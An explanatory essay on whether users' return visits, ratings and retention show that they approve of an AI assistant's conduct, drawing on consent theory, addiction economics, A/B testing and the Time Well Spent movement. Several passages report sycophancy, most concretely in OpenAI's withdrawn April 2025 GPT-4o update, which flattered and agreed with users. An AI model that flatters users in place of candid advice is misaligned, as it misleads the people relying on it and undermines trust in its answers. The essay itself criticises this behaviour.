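# Continued use, ratings and retention as evidence that users endorse an AI's conduct

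## What use metrics record, and what endorsing an AI's conduct means

Companies that run AI assistants track in detail how often users return, how long they stay, which answers they like and whether they keep paying. The people who build and defend these products often treat these metrics as a sign of approval. They reason that users who disliked how the assistant treated them would leave, so those who keep coming back must be content with it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes a version of this inference. It says that the company checks whether users return each day, week or month, and takes their return as a sign that they find the product "useful enough". But a person can find an assistant useful and still object to how it flatters or steers her, and the dispute is over whether her return visits can show that she has no such objection.

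Suppose a woman called Ruth talks to an assistant every evening. For March, the company's database records 31 visits averaging 38 minutes, twelve thumbs up, one thumbs down, and the renewal of her subscription on the 28th. It also records that she once picked the longer of two answers the app showed her side by side. It doesn't record her reasons. The entries would look the same whether she was planning lessons or couldn't sleep and had few people to talk to.

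### What the company counts

Most of Ruth's entries are use metrics, counts of what users do. Session length is the time from opening the app to leaving it, and a return visit is any session after the first. Companies usually group return visits by period and call a user "active" in a given day, week or month if she did at least one thing in it. For the weekly figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a user needs to send only one message in seven days.

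Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a set time:

retention at day *t* = (members of the starting group who are active at day *t*) ÷ (all members of the starting group)

If 1,000 people sign up on 1 March and 420 of them are active 90 days later, 90-day retention is 42%. Learning Loop's *HEART Framework*, a guide for product teams, recommends measuring retention after a week, a month or 90 days, depending on the product. Renewing a subscription is somewhat stronger evidence that a user wants the product, because she pays to continue, unless she has forgotten that she is paying.

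Companies also track whether use grows. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Their use could have grown because they found more uses for a good tool or because they stopped asking anyone else.

Ratings are explicit verdicts that users give inside the product, such as a thumbs up or down, stars, or a choice between two answers. They are closer to a judgement than minutes of use are, but each covers a single answer at the moment the user reads it, and Ruth rated only thirteen of several hundred answers. Researchers can try to fill the gap by estimating satisfaction from the conversations. According to a passage that National Review reprinted, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories),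 alongside direct feedback from users.

Product designers once distinguished more clearly between how much people use a product and how they feel about it. In 2010, *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, by the Google researchers Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, proposed a scheme called HEART, for happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. Happiness means users' attitudes, which a team often learns by survey. Engagement means how often and how intensively people use the product, as GV's *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product* explains. The template in Product Marketing Alliance's *The HEART Framework* (2024) mixes the two. Under engagement, it lists the goal that users "enjoy the platform" and takes more time spent on it as the signal that they do, whereas the Google researchers treated enjoyment as something to ask users about.

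### How an A/B test turns counts into a decision

An A/B test is an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the metrics. Say a company gives 10,000 users the current assistant (A) and another 10,000 a new one (B). A week later 40.0% of the first group are still active and 41.5% of the second. Chance alone would make two such groups differ a little. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much, is

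√(0.400 × 0.600 ÷ 10,000 + 0.415 × 0.585 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 1.5 points is a little over twice that, and by the usual convention the company concludes that the gap is real. Because it assigned users at random, it can also conclude that version B caused the gap. If its rule is to ship whichever version retains more people, it ships B.

Companies trust these tests because they show that version B caused the increase in retention, but they don't show why users stayed. Version B may have helped people more, or it may have ended each answer with a question that users found hard to ignore. The result also doesn't show how B affected individual users. A net gain of 150 people in 10,000 could mean that B kept 150 who would otherwise have left and lost nobody, or that it kept 400 and drove away 250 who would otherwise have stayed.

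OpenAI made a decision of this kind in April 2025, when choosing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers narrowed many candidates to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it put flattering and agreeing with users ahead of truth or good advice.

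### Four things a return visit may express

When Ruth opens the app, she may want to use it at that moment, enjoy using it, judge on reflection that the assistant treats her well, or consent to how it treats her. The first is closest to what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. These four often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

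A man with health anxiety asks an assistant about the same mole for the ninth time in one night. He badly wants reassurance, but it gives him no pleasure, and he thinks the habit is bad for him. He has never considered what he permits the assistant to do.

A user can enjoy an assistant without wanting to use it, thinking its work is good, or having agreed to use it. For example, a call-centre worker might laugh at the jokes made by the assistant her employer requires her to use to write up each call. She would rather not use it, she thinks its summaries are careless, and nobody asked for her agreement.

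Or suppose a school assigns a pupil a tutoring program that withholds the answer until he has tried the problem. He dreads opening it and finds the sessions dull, and the school never asked his permission. He still thinks a tutor should treat him this way.

Finally, a man with a gambling problem reads the terms of a coaching app, understands that it will question every purchase he makes, and signs up because he promised his sister. He has consented to this, even though he doesn't want to use the app, doesn't enjoy it and suspects that its methods are useless.

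That last case makes sense if consent is an act, as the political philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). On his account, a person who consents gives someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter may. Approval is an attitude, and either can exist without the other. People vote without intending to consent to anything, and people who have consented remain bound however they feel about it.

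Here, a user endorses an AI's conduct if they know what it did and approve of it on reflection. The pupil comes closest. The anxious man and the call-centre worker have not approved of anything on reflection, and the gambler has allowed something he does not think well of.

### When staying would count as endorsement

Ruth has never said that she endorses the assistant's conduct. An observer could infer endorsement from her continued use only if three conditions held.

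To endorse an assistant's conduct, a user would have to know what it did. Suppose it praised her plan to quit her job because its training had rewarded agreement, and she took the praise for a considered opinion. If she comes back the next evening, she is approving of candid advice, which she did not receive. Companies do not always tell users enough about how an assistant has changed. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information about what was different. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users noticed anyway and complained at once, so the lack of an announcement does not show that users were unaware of the change.

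Ruth would also have to be able to leave without too much difficulty. Many users can switch easily, because they can just download a rival assistant. Leaving is harder if the assistant holds two years of her notes, if her employer requires her to use it, or if she has come to treat it as a friend. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

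The remaining condition is independence, which means that Ruth judges the assistant by standards its conduct did not produce. Suppose she used to think a good adviser points out the weak spots in a plan, but after a year of the assistant's warm agreement, she thinks a good adviser takes her side. The assistant does very well by the standard it helped produce. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a situation produces it and people then cite it to justify that situation. Independence is the hardest of the three conditions to state well, because a strict reading also disqualifies a user who learned from the assistant to ask for sources and now values it for supplying them.

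### The precedent in political philosophy

Political philosophers faced this problem long before software companies did, because most citizens never agreed to be governed but have not left. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that anyone within a government's territory tacitly consents to it by being there. The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a person can give implied consent only if he thinks he has a choice. Hume argued that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice of leaving his country. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to the captain's rule by remaining on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he jumped off.

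The passenger example supports the condition that people be free to leave. Another of Hume's examples supports the condition of knowledge. He thought the truest tacit consent of this kind comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws.

Hume also imagined a usurper who rules for ten or a dozen years, without any sign of revolt, over people who abhor him. An army then restores the old king, and the people rejoice. They live as quietly under the king as they did under the usurper, so an observer cannot tell from their quiet which ruler they accept. Likewise, the strength of Ruth's staying as evidence that she endorses the assistant's conduct is the chance that she would stay if she endorsed it, divided by the chance that she would stay if she did not. If those chances are 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3, and an observer who began at even odds should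 move to 75% confidence. If leaving is so hard that the second chance is 85%, the ratio is about 1.06, and the observer should move to 51%.

Defenders of the companies can fairly reply to Hume that Ruth is much more like his foreigner, who chose to settle in a country, than his passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep. She chose to install the app and can stop using it without danger. But the foreigner knew the country's laws before he settled there, while an assistant's maker can change how it behaves overnight, after the user has started using it.

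Simmons turned Hume's intuition into a list. He starts from a board meeting at which the chairman proposes to move the next session to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The silence counts as consent, Simmons argues, if five conditions hold:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a reasonable period in which people may object, and the person knows how to do it.
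3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely damaging consequences for the person.

Simmons's first three conditions concern what the person understands, so they support the knowledge condition, although he has in mind knowledge of how to dissent more than knowledge of another party's conduct. The last two support freedom to leave. If board members could object only by cutting off an arm, or by resigning and forfeiting their benefits, their silence would not count as consent. Simmons did not require dissent to be free of all drawbacks, so a member who keeps quiet for fear that the chairman will not drive him to the station has still consented.

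Apps seldom give users a prompt to object. A renewal notice perhaps comes closest, if the user sees one. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing users a reminder in long sessions to consider a break. Its published example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither lets users object to how the assistant has behaved, and those who decide to take a break do so by pressing "This was helpful", which expresses approval.

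Simmons also considered whether a state could solve this problem by formally offering every citizen the choice to stay or go. Joseph Tussman, another theorist of consent, had argued that it could, since an unpleasant alternative is still an alternative. Simmons doubted it, because emigrants have to leave behind what most people value above all, which is their home, family and friends. Emigration may therefore be a disaster even for someone who can afford the fare. Leaving an app is a far smaller matter, but a user who leaves also cannot take with her a companion she has confided in for a year.

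Some philosophers accept a less strict standard. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, looks for tacit consent in the absence of active dissent rather than in residence. A company could use either view to presume that Ruth is content until she complains. But the strength of that presumption depends on her chance to rebut it, and so on what she knows and how she could object.

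Independence has much less support in this tradition. Simmons's five conditions include nothing about where a person's standards came from. Hume noticed that rule can produce its own acceptance. In his account, a nation gradually comes to regard the family it once thought usurpers as lawful rulers, and people eventually consent willingly because they believe long possession has given the prince a title. He did not think this invalidated the title, and he considered a line that had governed for many ages lawful even if it began in violence.

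Consent determines what one party may do to another, and it can be valid whatever shaped the tastes of the person who gave it. But the company also offers Ruth's approval as evidence that the assistant treated her well. If a year of flattery led her to value flattery, she would approve of it whether or not it had done her any good.

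## The case that people who keep coming back approve

If a company wants to know whether its assistant treats Ruth well, many economists would trust what she does more than what she says, because she gives up nothing by answering a question. She can praise an assistant she is about to abandon, or complain about one she intends to keep. But when she spent nearly 20 hours talking to the assistant in March and paid for another month, she gave up other things she could have done with that time and money.

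The argument from revealed preference is stronger when people repeat a choice. Ruth was guessing what the assistant would be like on her first visit, but by her 31st she had used it thirty times and could have downloaded a rival after any of those visits.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, criticise platforms for relying on this assumption, but they also show when it is reasonable. Suppose a user works through a stream of posts or videos. Each is worth *v* to her on average, and each costs her *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each item there is a chance *q* that she still wants more. If only her considered wishes decide when she stops, then

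expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, she looks at 10 items and gains 5. If the platform finds material that holds her interest longer, so that *q* rises to 0.95, she looks at 20 items and gains 10. Longer sessions then mean happier users, as long as the items are as good as before. If *v* also fell to 1.2, her session would still double, but her gain would drop to 4.

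Another difficulty for revealed preference is that Ruth chooses a whole assistant. She may put up with its flattery because it writes good lesson plans. An A/B test partly solves this, since a company can change how much the assistant flatters and leave the rest alone. If users return less often to the franker version, a defender can say that they prefer the flattery and don't merely tolerate it. But that preference would fall short of endorsement unless the users knew what the company had changed.

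### When use is a habit

A critic may answer that Ruth isn't choosing by her 31st visit, because she has formed a habit. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that people can choose even a strong habit with foresight. They count someone as potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Their examples include jogging, religion and music as well as cigarettes and heroin.

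In their model, a person's past consumption leaves behind a stock, *S*, which affects how much she enjoys the good today. In its simplest form the stock changes like this:

change in *S* = current consumption − δ*S*

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes her worse off later, and with a beneficial one it makes her better off. A rational person takes this into account. To the price of a cigarette she adds the money value of the harm it will do her, and from the price of a run she subtracts the benefit to come. If she smokes anyway, she has judged it worth the full price.

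Ruth's evenings could fit either description. After some months the assistant has a record of her pupils and projects, so earlier conversations make each new one more useful. Or the conversations may be replacing her friends, which would leave her lonelier later. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that she has weighed the consequences in both cases.

Becker and Murphy's best evidence comes from smoking. The US Surgeon General reported on its dangers in 1964, and they cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen 34% by 1975. Among men aged 21 to 24, the smoking rate fell by more than a third over the same period, although the worst harm was still decades away for them. They conclude that most smokers were not ignoring the future.

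They also answer the objection that addicts are often miserable, which seems odd if addiction is a rational choice. People often become addicted because something has already made them unhappy, such as a death or a divorce, and on this theory, taking the addictive good away would make them unhappier still.

Later tests gave the theory mixed support. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier results in its favour were very fragile, but also found strong evidence that people smoke less after a state announces a cigarette tax rise and before it takes effect. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others, so the defence is weakest for a product with many teenage users.

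Even the favourable results don't show approval. A smoker who hates the habit and is struggling to quit might also cut down before a tax rise. Becker and Murphy also define rationality so loosely that it covers people who give the future no weight, and they themselves ask whether such a person deserves to be called rational. The decline in smoking also began with information about its risks. A smoker who bought another packet in 1955 without knowing the risk could not have been showing that she accepted it.

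### The Bing bug

Some of the best evidence against crude use metrics comes from people who run A/B tests professionally. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals at the time were its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so by these figures the bug looked like a large improvement.

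Users who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads now looked relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, taking more money at first but losing customers over time.

To find a better metric, they split the total into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

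A search session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users each group contains. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, because more may mean that users are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. The experimenters therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, on the premise that satisfied users come back more often.

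Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users each make 10 visits a month, with 2 queries per visit, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per visit to 2.3, and a few annoyed users stay away, so visits per user fall to 9.8. Total queries still rise by about 13%. A team would take this rise for an improvement if it tracked only total queries, but the drop in visits per user would lead it to look for the fault.

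Greg Linden, who worked at Amazon, describes a similar experience there with pop-up advertisements on his blog (glinden, 2012). The ads won their A/B tests by raising revenue in the very short term. They stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were harming customers' long-term happiness and, with it, revenue. In a later book, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a company that looked only at revenue might fill its site with ads, and they explain that Bing weighs revenue against several measures of users' experience, including sessions per user.

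The serious version of the view relies on whether people return, rather than on clicks or minutes. Its premise suits a search engine well, because people mostly open one when they have something to look up. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. The premise suits Ruth's assistant less well on nights when she opens it because she can't sleep, since she has no task for it to complete.

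### A model in which returning reflects value

A return visit can reasonably be treated differently from a long session, because someone who is already scrolling may carry on without thinking, but someone who has been away for three days has to decide to come back. Even in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where an impulsive self can prolong a session, the user's forward-looking side decides whether to visit.

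Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this intuition into a statistical model. The four researchers work at Meta, and they allow that impulse as well as value can bring people back. They borrow the labels System 1, for quick and impulsive decisions, and System 2, for slow ones that serve a person's long-term goals. In their model, every visit raises the chance of another for a while:

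rate of return = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*))

Here *s* is the time since a given past visit, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. The terms marked 1 describe impulse and those marked 2 describe value. Each α is the average number of further visits that a visit directly prompts, which depends on what the user saw. Each β is how quickly that effect fades.

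The model assumes that impulse fades faster than value (β₁ > β₂). Most of the simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, so one unit of time after a visit, the pull of impulse has fallen to about 2% of its starting strength and the pull of value to 37%. After three units, the pull of impulse is almost gone, while 5% of the pull of value remains. A user who comes back after a long gap is therefore probably not acting on impulse.

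Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform can recover both parts from the timing of a user's visits and a record of what it showed her, given enough data and certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and what the platform shows must not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. A platform that saves its most tempting material for people who have been away would break the second condition.

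They tested the method on data simulated from the model itself. It recovered the user's impulsive and considered tastes accurately when the two speeds were far apart, but estimated them very poorly when the speeds were equal. Recommending items by estimated value gave simulated users the most benefit possible in the set-up. Recommending them by a blend of the two tastes gave little more than half as much once impulse and value were even slightly opposed.

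These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. They might not, most obviously because of habit. The method separates a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Agarwal and colleagues call the slow one utility because they expect people to get bored of material that only grips them. But if Ruth opens the app at ten every night out of habit, that pull could last for months, and the method would count it as utility.

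The paper leaves out long-term addiction, in which a user's visits may have little to do with her experience on the platform, and acknowledges that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. Earlier studies found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention, which is the paper's reason for expecting that, across users as a whole, return visits are a better guide than engagement. That modest claim is probably fair, but it concerns averages and may not hold for Ruth.

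They also warn against maximising the number of daily active users. A platform could raise that number by making every session gripping enough for the impulse to last until the next one. If impulse takes a week to fade, a daily user never stays away long enough for anyone to tell what brings her back.

### What the companies claim

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI makes much the same argument as Bing's experimenters. The company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It gives the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app. OpenAI still treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and it expects people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps to subscribe "for the long haul". It therefore describes its goals as aligned with its users' goals.

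In the same post, OpenAI also sets itself the test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. They couldn't answer that with any use metric and would have to look at how the assistant behaved.

Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that the product was on track for 700 million weekly active users, up from 500 million at the end of March. Users clearly found it worth opening. But this 40% growth came over a period that included the April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew as a mistake, so usage can grow even when the product behaves in ways that the company itself rejects.

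A year later, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who thought people want AI "to give time back". Brockman's evidence was that staff disliked getting requests for help from a co-worker's ChatGPT, even when they would gladly have helped the co-worker. A count of messages would not have shown these objections.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended a bolder version of the inference in a Los Angeles court in February 2026. A 20-year-old woman, Kaley, claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. He testified to a "basic assumption" that people will do something more if it is valuable to them. This goes further than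 OpenAI or Bing's experimenters would, since it treats time spent as evidence in itself.

Zuckerberg distinguished this assumption from telling staff to increase the time users spent. He said that Meta once had such goals but that he had replaced them with "utility and value". Good Morning America (2026) reported that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced a 2016 email about raising time spent by 12% over three years, and that Zuckerberg replied "we changed that". Lanier also showed jurors later "milestones" that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

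Lanier then asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here," Zuckerberg answered. He was right to concede the point, so Meta needs some other reason to rule out addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had offered one a week earlier when he disputed that people can be clinically addicted to social media (Ortutay, 2026). In a separate case in New Mexico, Zuckerberg also rejected the claim that Meta's apps are addictive (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

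The defence lawyers argued instead that Kaley turned to the platforms to cope with or escape from her existing troubles (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). Becker and Murphy say much the same about unhappy addicts. If the lawyers are right, Kaley's use shows only that she found the apps better than her alternatives at the time.

Some Meta employees have looked for evidence beyond use. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment by outside researchers and Meta employees in which Facebook's feed responded over several months to what volunteers said about it.

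### People do leave tools that visibly fail them

Mosseri also told the court that profiting from decisions that harm people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run. Kohavi and colleagues relied on the same idea when they predicted that customers would abandon a search engine with poor results. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes it in a formal model, in which a user visits more often while the recommendations are good enough, but less and less often if their quality stays low, until she leaves.

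Retention can be good evidence of how well an assistant works. Suppose 90% of users stay for another month with an assistant that gets train times right, and only 20% stay with one that keeps getting them wrong. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that a user has stayed should become about 82% confident that she has the reliable one. Measuring retention doesn't require a survey, and the company can't easily fake it.

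Inferring approval from continued use depends on users being able to see the assistant's faults. A teacher who is given a wrong train time finds out when she reaches the station. But if the assistant praises her weak lesson plan, she may blame the class when the lesson goes badly, and open the app that evening to ask what to do about them.

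## The "time well spent" case that use and approval come apart

People also keep using products whose faults they recognize. A man who watches one related video after another until 2 a.m. may know at midnight that he will regret it. The critics in this section think cases like his are common, and that a company can therefore learn little from his watch time about what he approves of.

Tristan Harris made the argument in *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (2013), a set of slides for his colleagues at Google, where he was a designer. He anticipated the reply that users make their own choices and answered, "Not always." He thought people have predictable weaknesses that successful products exploit. People forecast badly. A user notified of a new photo of herself decides whether she wants to see it, when she should be deciding whether to stop what she is doing and spend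 20 minutes on Facebook. Unpredictable rewards are hard to resist, so refreshing an inbox is a little like pulling the lever of a slot machine. And if the next item takes no effort to reach, people move on to it before they have considered stopping.

His remedies were mild. He wanted designs that would help people foresee the consequences of a click, with enough friction to let them pause. Google already added such friction to the unhealthy snacks in its offices by keeping them in jars, slightly out of sight.

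Harris sent the slides to about ten people. He recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Questioning What You Do* (2024) that 150 people had them open at once the next morning and 450 later that day, and that colleagues mentioned them to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, in three meetings. In a later talk, *An ethical attention economy* (2015), Harris proposed that companies stop maximising time spent and adopt a rating for "Time Well Spent". According to Deutsche Telekom's profile of him, he left Google in 2016 to work on a non-profit initiative of that name. By 2018 he was leading the Center for Humane Technology, which carried on the work.

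The movement's central claim is that products compete for attention, so companies find designs that keep people using them whether or not those people would choose to continue. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A company that tests a hundred changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions will keep some that help users and some that exploit a weakness. If it gave up the exploitative ones, it would risk losing users to a rival. Harris called this an arms race in his slides and a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" in an interview with PBS. He also described products competing with other activities, telling an audience in 2018 that Netflix's "stated goal is to eat into sleep" (Fortune, 2018).

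If Harris is right, long sessions show that a product's design keeps people using it, but not whether they approve or disapprove of the product.

### What Moment's users thought of their time

The movement tried to measure the gap between use and approval with Moment, an iPhone app that tracks people's screen time and helps them limit it. For each app on their phones, Moment asked users, "Are you happy with your time spent?" It then compared how much time happy and unhappy users spent on each app.

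The published figures differ between editions of the results. The Washington Times (2017) reported in August on an edition covering 200,000 iPhone users, in which unhappy Facebook users spent 59 minutes a day on the app. *Happy Apps, Unhappy Apps* (2019), a blog post about the Center's ranking, gives the same 59 minutes for unhappy users and 22 for happy users. In the February 2018 edition, published by the Internet Health Report, the figures are 47 and 18. In both editions, unhappy users spent about 2.6 to 2.7 times as long on Facebook as happy users. For the game Candy Crush, the ratio was nearly four, with 47 minutes for unhappy users and 12 for happy users.

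Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable* used ratings from January to early August 2017 and found that 61% of the Facebook users who gave a rating were unhappy with their time there, compared with 4% for Spotify. Happy users did not spend more time than unhappy ones on any app with at least 1,000 ratings. In this sample, then, longer use of an app is some evidence that the user was unhappy with it, the opposite of what one would expect from Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" in court.

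The sample is poor, though. People who install an app to limit their screen time are probably already worried about it, and most of them didn't give ratings. Baer's *The apps that make us happiest* describes an edition in which Moment had usage data from half a million people and ratings from about 20,000 of them, or 4%.

A much better sample does suggest that the worry is widespread. Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (2026) surveyed 9,750 US adults in May and June 2026 about their smartphones. Seven in ten adults under 30 said they spent too much time on them, as did a quarter of those aged 65 and older. But Pew asked about phone use as a whole, so its survey can't show which apps people would cut back on.

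Moment's figures also can't show that long sessions made anyone unhappy. A lonely or anxious person may spend an hour on Facebook because she already feels bad, as Meta's lawyers argued about Kaley. The Internet Health Report misread the figures when it treated 18 minutes as the point at which Facebook stops making people happy. The figures compare different people, so someone who cut her use from 47 minutes to 18 might be no happier. Experiments that pay people to stop using a product are better evidence of cause.

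Moment's question was also limited to time spent. Ruth could regret spending 38 minutes a night with her assistant and still think it treats her well. Nor do people object to every app that takes up a lot of their day. Baer reports high happiness ratings for Skype, at almost 60 minutes a day, and for FaceTime, at about 40. Still, the survey shows that many people return to an app daily, for long periods, while disapproving of how much they use it.

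### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Harris blames advertising, arguing that a company that sells its users' attention will always seek more of it, as Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* (2018) reports. An assistant funded by subscriptions would avoid this problem if advertising were the only cause. But in a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform designed only to make its users happy can still harm them if it infers what they want from what they do.

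Without impulse, the model supported the companies. The full version gives the user two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to visit. As before, *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, *W* is what the user's time is worth, and *q* is the chance that the reflective self still wants more. The impulsive self only reacts to the item in front of it. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether she stays. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", after foods such as potato chips that people keep eating after they want to stop.

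A session then has two phases. It begins with the items she wants and ends with any that impulse adds once she has had enough. The extra items are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost *W* each:

expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose *q* = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average, and let *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

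| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Items impulse adds | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her sessions grow from 6 items to 14, but she gets no more value from them and her net benefit falls from 9 to 1.

The company sees only the session length. It would see the same rise to 14 items if it had kept *p* at 0.5 and found better material, so that she wanted 13 items instead of five. Her net benefit would then be 25. An A/B test that measured session length would score the two changes equally.

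If the company keeps raising *p*, its figures improve steadily as sessions grow to about 15 items, where her net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that, her reflective self stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

This partly supports treating return visits as evidence of approval, because if the reflective self decides whether to visit, a user who comes back must expect to gain something overall. But she would come back as readily for a net benefit of 1 as for one of 9, so her return shows only that she finds the product better than nothing. It doesn't show even that if she never decided to visit, for instance because a friend's message had a video from the platform embedded in it.

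The model also assumes that she can estimate her benefit accurately, but bad forecasting was the first weakness on Harris's list. Suppose she believes that *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.95. She expects a net benefit of 9, but impulse adds 19 items and leaves her 9 worse off than if she had stayed away. She might learn this after a few visits, as an economist would expect, but many people go on believing that they will only check their phone for a minute.

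### When longer sessions still serve users

Engagement can still be a reasonable guide on some platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length gives users nearly the best result available if everything the platform could show is about equally valuable and none of it is very moreish. They compare such a platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad, since guests who eat more of it probably wanted more.

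Moreishness isn't always bad for users, because material that grips people is often more enjoyable too. In the example above, suppose that the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Her net benefit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, before falling to 5.5 when *p* is 0.9. A company that kept lengthening her sessions would help her at first and harm her later, and it couldn't tell from session length alone when the change happened.

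Session length can also mislead when the user isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The viewer chooses to watch every part because she wants to learn the skill, and the platform has made that slow. An assistant could lengthen sessions in the same way by spreading one answer over six messages.

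To find out which situation it is in, a platform needs information besides session length. It could ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did. It could also insert a break, after which people who still want more will carry on and people who were continuing only on impulse can leave. If many leave, the material is probably moreish. OpenAI's reminders in long ChatGPT sessions could supply this kind of evidence if the company counted how many people stopped after seeing one.

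Surveys taken straight after a session would also help. In the model, if *p* is greater than *q*, then beyond a certain length, longer sessions go with lower net benefit. Moment's results are similar, but only suggestive, because they compare different people's daily totals and the theorem concerns single sessions.

### Facebook takes up the phrase

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that his goal for the year was to make time on Facebook "time well spent". The company had already begun showing fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017, and Facebook (2018) told investors that its changes had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. By its own estimate, that was about 5% of the total, or around two minutes for each daily user.

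Facebook then made the bigger change, altering how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site or app. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the company would predict which posts were likely to start conversations and show those higher up. Zuckerberg said he expected time spent to fall again.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to reconstruct how Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions." A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a message 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Before those multipliers, a significant comment earned the same 30 points whether the commenter was congratulating a friend or insulting another commenter.

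The documents also show a motive that Facebook had publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

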